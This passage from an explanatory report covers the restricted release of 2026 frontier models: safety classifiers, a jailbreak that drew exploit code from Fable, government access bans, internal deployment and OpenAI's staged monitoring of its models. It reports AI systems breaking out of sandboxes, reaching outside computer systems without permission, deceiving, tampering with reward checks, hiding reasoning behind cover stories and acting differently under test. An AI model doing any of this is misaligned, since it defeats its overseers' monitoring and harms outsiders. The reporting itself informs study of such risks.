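Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. At launch, however, they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so people working in those fields would encounter them much more often than other users.

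Most people whose requests are blocked are likely to be innocent, because attackers are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and the classifiers catch 99% of these but also flag 4% of the harmless ones, they will block 99 harmful requests and 3,996 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in 41 would then be harmful. A developer can reduce false alarms by loosening the classifiers, but they will miss more attacks. It can also identify legitimate specialists and give them the unblocked model, which is why there is a second version.

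Anthropic offered a reward for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out such methods completely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect attempts before they succeeded. To help with detection, it began keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days, even when they used the model through other companies' cloud services.

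One of Fable's limits caused a dispute almost immediately. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, notes that the classifiers also flagged requests about building cutting-edge AI, a category that Anthropic's launch post had not listed. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology site that relied on second-hand reports, the system at first worsened Fable's answers to flagged requests without telling anyone. From 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic openly sent such requests to Opus 4.8 and gave developers a machine-readable reason.

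Anthropic was right to drop the hidden limit, which treated researchers badly. Anyone comparing Fable with another model on AI research tasks would have recorded a false result and had no way of knowing. Independent tests are one of the few checks on what a developer says about a closed model. The one advantage of a hidden limit is that people who don't know about it won't try to get around it.

Anthropic later replaced version 5 with 5.1 and then, on 9 November, with 5.2. The November prices in the table come from CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026). The last row comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and covers tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment).

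| | Version 5, June | Version 5.2, November |
|---|---|---|
| What answers a request that Fable blocks | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 for hacking, Opus 5 for biology |
| Who can use Mythos | Glasswing partners, with selected biologists to follow | Organisations that pass a check for security or life sciences work |
| Price per million tokens sent and received | $10 and $50 | $8 and $40 |
| Tests in which Mythos used files or passwords from outside the sandbox | 39% | 3.1% |

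Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust. The drop could mean that the classifiers became more precise or that Anthropic loosened them, so the claim of equal robustness depends on the company's tests against attackers. Three outside groups, including the UK institute, tested the underlying model before its release. Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models were more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which makes the low figure in the last row harder to interpret.

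By November, business customers who had not passed the security check could use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws. Anthropic could offer the stronger model without vetting every customer because the product limited what they could use it for. Google had taken the same approach with a much weaker model in AI Test Kitchen.

### The American government's part

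While Anthropic was expanding Glasswing, the White House was planning its own early access arrangement. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to let the government examine powerful models before release.

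BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government can have the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The trusted partners get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure. This is much like the staged release Anthropic was practising, except that the government gets the model first. Trump said in the opening of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that his administration refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

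Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone.

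Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had phrased requests in a way that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak added no marginal risk, because attackers could already download models that could do the same tasks. It gave those tasks to weaker models, and several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but the government published no evidence to counter them.

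Anthropic also objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps. It did not deny that a government should be able to block a dangerous release, but it wanted this power to rest on a law, with a transparent process and technical evidence.

The ban lasted 18 days. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. By Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, other models would give attackers the same help anyway. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic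 to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic made several promises as part of the settlement. It would give the government longer early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, let officials test the safeguards as well as the models, and warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, which asks four things:

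- how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale might have prevented the argument if the government had accepted the scores.

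On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it first gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. CAISI, the American testing body that had evaluated DeepSeek, examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July.

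In the announcement, OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, people defending computer systems and partners abroad. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman had told employees much the same. It also noted that choosing a list of customers with the government went well beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order.

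OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in this view, but its point about defenders is a good one, because an official who approves customers one at a time will not get to small hospitals or volunteer software maintainers. The preview also covered models that hardly seemed to need it. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* describes Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. In the preview's favor, the delay lasted only 13 days, and an independent body tested the models before the public could use them.

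It is hard to say how voluntary any of this was. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after the government shut down the best models of OpenAI's main competitor, while one of them was still offline.

### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI had been planning restricted access before Anthropic's Mythos became public. In December 2025 it warned that its future models might be able to break into well-defended systems, and said it would soon give security professionals tiered access to stronger abilities, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*. Anthropic was the first to hold back a whole flagship model because of such risks.

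OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more by ability than by customer. It rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September and paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. The public version declines advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the model's full abilities. This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos.

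On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected members of Daybreak Red, its access tier for people whose job is to attack systems with permission. It said it would extend access to the rest of the tier within weeks. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

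Reports differ on how many of these flaws maintainers had fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), summarising the security news site CyberScoop, says they had patched them all. NDTV says only that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA also relays a cost of $1.2 million for the search, or about $1,270 per Linux flaw, which a criminal group with a similar model could easily afford.

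Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each started a flagship launch with a limited group of users in under six months.

### Whether a head start helps defenders

The argument for vetted access is that if defenders get a powerful model some months before attackers do, they can find and fix the worst software flaws first. By June, Glasswing's partners had used their early access to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

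After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, tell the maintainer, write a patch and get people to install it. Anthropic said in June that these steps had become the bottleneck. Suppose maintainers can deal with 1,000 serious flaws a month. Closing the original 10,000 would take ten months, so if attackers got a similar model after six months, 4,000 would still be open. Faster patching would therefore help as much as a longer head start, and Anthropic began moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

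Each new model also finds flaws that the last one missed. Mozilla worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to make Firefox safer, and a Mozilla engineer said every round had left fewer and subtler bugs. But he also said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what 5.1 had found, and OpenAI's model still found 81 serious flaws in Firefox. Defenders probably need early access to every major new model, not just Mythos Preview.

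The most serious objection is that access was limited to a small and initially wealthy group. Glasswing began with some of the richest technology companies and had about 200 members after the June expansion. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in 1,000 of them had access. The defence is that members maintain software other people depend on. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic chose the new partners in June partly on that basis, estimating that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

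That defence does not help an organisation whose own unusual software has flaws that no partner will look for. It is also weaker outside the United States. Anthropic had brought in partners from more than 15 countries, but when the government allowed Mythos 5 back on 26 June, only American organisations could use it. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers in Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of OpenAI's programme, felt disadvantaged against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

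A leak of the weights is less of a danger here than it was with LLaMA, because Glasswing's members use the model over an API and never hold the weights. News of the model still leaked in March, before Anthropic had announced anything, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired. Attackers can also learn from each published patch where a flaw was, and exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

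Some people suspected the restriction was marketing, and Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention. But he thought the caution was justified, and the evidence he checked supports him. A more plausible suspicion is that Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve everybody. It charged $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received for Mythos Preview, more than twice the price of the June models. Even in June, it planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity. There's no direct evidence that a shortage affected the decision in April, but it would have meant that Anthropic lost much less by limiting access, just as Google lost little by waiting in 2020.

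Competition limits how long restricted access can give defenders a head start. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI had one sooner. On one hacking benchmark, *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 61% for GPT-6 Cyber and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, though the figures are only roughly comparable because the two companies used different tasks. OpenAI also restricts its model, so defenders keep most of their head start, but they would lose it if a developer published the weights of a similar model. If open models stay about eight months behind, one as good as Mythos Preview would appear around December 2026, and software maintainers who never got into these programmes could download it on the same day as attackers.

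## Models kept inside the company, 2024 to December 2026

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) rejected incremental release. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had powerful models that the public could not use, and some of their employees thought those models should never be released.

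### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever wanted to keep his researchers away from the commercial pressure to keep improving products and answering rivals. SSI's founders thought that without customers they could "scale in peace". Sutskever's years at OpenAI probably influenced this view. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI focused more on products, which reportedly left his team with fewer resources for safety research, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

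SSI's plan avoids one drawback of early release, since rivals have no product to copy. But investors still put money into the race. In 2025 SSI raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation with no product or revenue, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The plan also carries the risk Altman described in 2023, of having only one chance to get a powerful system right.

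Sutskever later moved towards OpenAI's position. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He thought people found it very hard to imagine powerful AI from descriptions and needed to see it. He said that even if SSI went straight for superintelligence, it would release the result gradually. This is close to OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adapt, and it carries some weight because Sutskever had no product to sell. But he still saw advantages in staying out of the market, and he did not commit SSI to an earlier product.

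SSI's investors have said more in public than the company has. In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, then said he had access to what would be the year's most important new model, without naming it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Investors benefit from such excitement, and SSI does not appear to have launched anything since. Sutskever has not publicly withdrawn the founding plan, but launching an ordinary language model first would depart from it.

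Experts quoted by Globes expected SSI's model to keep learning after release by changing its own weights as it reads. If they are right, tests before release would cover only the model's initial state. Releasing it to a small group first would then be more useful than it is for today's models, because the developer would need to watch how the model changed.

### The risks of an unreleased model

In the 2025 paper *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, argued that internal deployment needs oversight of its own. A company can use its best model for AI research to help build a better one, which then speeds up work on the next. If the company releases none of these models, outsiders may not notice the acceleration. A model with aims its developers did not intend could pass those aims on to its successors or weaken the controls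 on itself. Even if the model does as it is told, the company could gain a great deal of power without governments or competitors knowing.

Anthropic disclosed one such model, "Model 2", in August 2026. Anthropic said its staff used the model "heavily" for coding, work by agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had no plans to release the model. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions and a smaller advance than Mythos had been over Opus 4.6, so it is not evidence of a huge hidden leap. It does show that a company can rely on a model that no customer has tried. If the data it generates is used to train later models, the public may also encounter some of its faults indirectly.

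Employees often give a model more access than customers can. At OpenAI, they can connect internal models to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of an OpenAI safety statement. During the summer of 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission, affecting people who had never chosen to use those models.

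OpenAI described its response in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their abilities. Its new monitoring works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine what the model has done and any reasoning they can read.
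3. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the concerning activity coming to light.
4. For the most serious alerts, staff who can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity.

By November OpenAI could stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reported. Most of the delay came before the order, because noticing the problem and deciding what to do could take an hour, long enough for an agent to do considerable damage. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. Until the summer, OpenAI had concentrated on the internal uses it considered riskiest and left some training and test runs with tools unmonitored. It learned from using the models that this was not enough, and some of the harm fell on outsiders.

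Outsiders could test DeepSeek R1 without asking anyone, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. thezvi's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI has since agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. This could narrow the gap in access, but OpenAI still chooses the evaluators and controls what they see.

While a model stays inside the company, the public falls behind. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had built with an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame (2026) reported that the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. People could read the proof but not use the model. Other mathematicians lose a useful tool, and society gets less practice with new abilities. OpenAI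 considered that practice one of the main benefits of early release.

These arguments show that withholding a model leaves part of the risk in place, but that doesn't mean releasing it would be safer. A company that releases a model normally keeps using it internally, and outsiders can then misuse it too. The case for release therefore depends on people learning enough from the model to justify the added danger. That was plausible for ChatGPT, but it is much harder to argue for a model that is very good at breaking into computers, unless the developer can block that ability.

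California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is one of the few laws that deal with internal use. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency office, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries. The law counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. A company that follows SSI's original plan would have no revenue, so these duties would not apply to it, however powerful its model became. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models on the market, and China's Interim Measures exempt services that a developer does not offer to the public.

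### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best public model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its instructions while pursuing a task.

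The concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it might do something dangerous on its own, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 and Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview mainly because people might misuse them. Vetting customers would not have solved this problem, since an honest customer could give the model an ordinary task and still get a dangerous result.

OpenAI also described the problem in milder terms, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, Bloomberg (2026) reported. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* said that it often ignored instructions. A model that ignores instructions is a poor product as well as a safety risk, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold it back. Still, the decision hurt OpenAI. The company announced it the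 day before its annual developer conference, where it launched a cheaper, less capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to dismiss the cancellation as publicity, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and train later versions to behave better. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's report on the launch mostly covered business uses, such as building financial models, and gave no figures for deception or unauthorised actions, the faults that had stopped the release of 6.1. In thezvi's opinion, the new model was more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

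The next day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. OpenAI now wanted a safety case for its models, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. According to IT之家, OpenAI admitted that its stricter requirements would slow releases, but said they would make it more confident about going ahead. It also disclosed that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got limited internet access on 20 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI now monitored every internal use of a model with tools.

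This was a substantial change from the early argument for iterative deployment. OpenAI still expected to learn from each model, but it now asked for much more evidence before letting anyone, including its own staff, use it.

### The staff who want models withheld

On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and whether to train new ones at all. More than two dozen people who knew of the discussions told Axios that the unreleased models were far more capable than anything on sale and had been difficult, sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

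The sources blamed two problems in training. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and a capable model can find ways to pass without doing what its developers wanted. For example, if a company rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of checks, the model could write a working program or tamper with the checks. Both earn the reward, so training can strengthen the habit of tampering as easily as the habit of writing working programs.

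The other problem is that some of the most advanced internal models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote false "cover stories" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers watch for cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If the reports are true, they also weaken OpenAI's argument for learning from use, because a developer can study millions of conversations and still draw the wrong conclusion if the model behaves well only when there are signs that someone will check.

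Some of the people Axios interviewed thought the companies could solve the control problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Business Today described a compromise in which a company would build the model into products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians without giving the public access to the model's full abilities.

| Option | Misuse by outsiders | Uncontrolled behaviour by the model |
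|---|---|---|
| Offer it only through specialised products | Limited by what each product allows | Possible in the products and inside the company |
| Keep it for internal use | Requires theft of the weights or a dishonest employee | Possible inside the company, and outside if the model escapes |
| Do not train it | None from this model | None from this model |

Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The first remark is correct, but it doesn't address the argument of employees who wanted training to stop. If a model is dangerous even inside the company, that is a reason not to build it yet. Anthropic's better answer was that it had already delayed a model's training to improve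 security. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements.

The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI had already said publicly that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessors, which makes the account more plausible. Exame noted that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. The day before the Axios report, OpenAI had begun offering a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT.

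### Proposals to pace development

On 12 September, Amodei had written in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but added that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put it more strongly the same day, saying that people had to pace the frontier to survive. A month earlier, the two companies had been in roughly opposite positions. OpenAI had slowed its work on Astra, while Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

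Anthropic's later delay in training its next model shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a voluntary slowdown. In his second essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called the wait of at least six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said no security incident had prompted it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the training start. It accepted that some delay was probably real, since Anthropic had mentioned it to investors in a prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

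Tech Trenches also noted that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic's shares to its global indexes on the day of the announcement, which forced some funds to buy them. The shares' 7% rise that morning is therefore only weak evidence that companies can afford to wait.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that outsiders might be able to check. On 22 November he suggested that developers agree not to pass certain capability thresholds until they could understand and monitor their models better, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

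(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so a lower number means a better model. A limit would forbid developers from going below an agreed figure.

Perplexity is precise, but companies could compare their figures only if they used the same hidden text and allowed for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. It also mainly reflects the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning, which the Axios sources named as a main cause of recent gains, can make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a far more capable agent. OpenAI proposed using other tests alongside perplexity, and Pachocki did not say where the first limit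 should be.

OpenAI developed the idea in an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and thought the first test should be whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI said its pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often didn't know whether other companies followed similar standards. A shared limit would address that problem and, unlike a promise to release in small steps, would also apply to models that nobody planned to release.

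### Who should decide

The day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson wrote in the newsletter Transformer that the decision was right but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it reportedly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. It also stood to profit from having the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI behaved well, Google, Meta or xAI might see its delay as a chance to catch up. Jackson wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

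Amodei hopes companies will also influence one another. He says he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Other companies, he says, then take more interest in those practices. thezvi accepts that this can work, but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too. A company that thinks it is losing that race can drop the practices it adopted.

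The strongest objection to government control is that the American government published no evidence when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. That is a better reason to set clear legal standards than to let companies judge themselves. OpenAI also accepted part of the argument for government control. In a policy statement that autumn, it said it would press for international ways of "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

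After the Axios report, the Democratic senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act, IBTimes UK reported. Democrats had just made large gains in the midterm elections, but President Trump still opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

A government that reviewed only releases would also have had no say over Model 2, which Anthropic was using every day and did not intend to release. To cover such models, officials would need to inspect them during training or when employees first start using them. That would give the state a much larger role inside private companies, and its inspectors would need the same protection against theft and leaks as the developers.

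## How large the steps between public releases were

The main American developers' written rules don't require small steps between public models, but the steps could still have been small in practice. The best data on this come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's score for the general ability of most major language models. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the highest score among public models typically rose by about two points at a time, a tenth of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Individual companies took larger steps, including one of almost 20 points by Meta.

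### How the index works

No single benchmark can track three years of progress, because a test that was hard for GPT-4 is too easy for the newest models. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks. Many models have scores on several of them, so Epoch can work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others and compare models that were tested on different ones.

The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one CAISI used to compare DeepSeek's models with American ones. It assumes that

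expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is the same function as in CAISI's formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the results it has, and C is the model's index score.

Scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a ten-point gain is in theory equally impressive anywhere on it. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an illustrative steepness of 0.2, a model rated 150 would score 50%, one rated 152 would score 60%, and one rated 156 would score 77%.

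Epoch also compared the index with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a two-point gain lengthens it by about a third, and a six-point gain more than doubles it.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

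The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Each row is a date when a public model beat every earlier one. If a company released several models on the same day, only the best one counts.

| Released | Model | Score | Gain | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | | |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 | 0.32 | 352 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.61 | 1.10 | 40 |
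| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.80 | 1.19 | 34 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.64 | 84 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
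| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

The median of the 17 gains is 1.96 points, and the median interval is 49 days. The two largest gains came from OpenAI's first reasoning models and make up 12.67 of the 36.29 points, or 35%. No other gain was larger than 3.2 points.

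The median depends on how one counts models released on the same day. On 12 September 2024, for example, OpenAI released both o1-preview (135.77) and o1-mini. Counting each same-day release as a separate step lowers the median to 1.17 points. But nobody had time to learn from o1-preview before o1-mini arrived, so counting one step per date is fairer.

Some of the smallest gains may be measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so its 0.77-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro could easily be error. GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead in an earlier edition of the data. Excluding records that beat the previous one by less than a point raises the median gain only to 2.33 points, so the typical step was small with or without them.

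Starting the count at GPT-4 leaves out the step to GPT-4 itself, which makes the record look smoother than it was. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closest model in the data to the one behind the original ChatGPT, scored 112.95, about 13 points below GPT-4. The step to GPT-4 was therefore probably twice as large as any public step since. It came three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, around the time OpenAI was arguing against sudden leaps.

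The steps after Fable 5 look ordinary. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. By late October, however, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch re-estimates every score as new results come in, and this revision was as large as a typical step between releases, so gains are only reliable when both scores come from the same edition.

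Small steps also add up quickly when they are only weeks apart. Epoch found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, the score rises 1.9 points in 49 days, almost the same as the median gain. Progress had sped up, but the steps were small because releases were frequent. The best public model on 9 June 2026 scored more than 15 points higher than the best one a year earlier. This yearly change matters more than the size of each release for OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adapt.

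### Steps within each company

Companies take turns setting the record, so the steps between industry records can be smaller than the steps between any one company's own records. The next table counts the dates on which each developer beat its own previous best, starting from its first general-purpose model in the September data. It treats Meta's two Llama 4 models as one launch. The last column counts the days from September 2025 to August 2026 on which each developer released any model that Epoch scored.

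| Developer | Steps | Median gain | Largest gain | Median days between own records | Release days in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 2.3 | 7.6 (o1-mini) | 58 | 9 |
| Google | 10 | 2.5 | 10.2 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 113 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 2.9 | 8.5 (V3) | 111 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 3.0 | 7.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73 | 10 |
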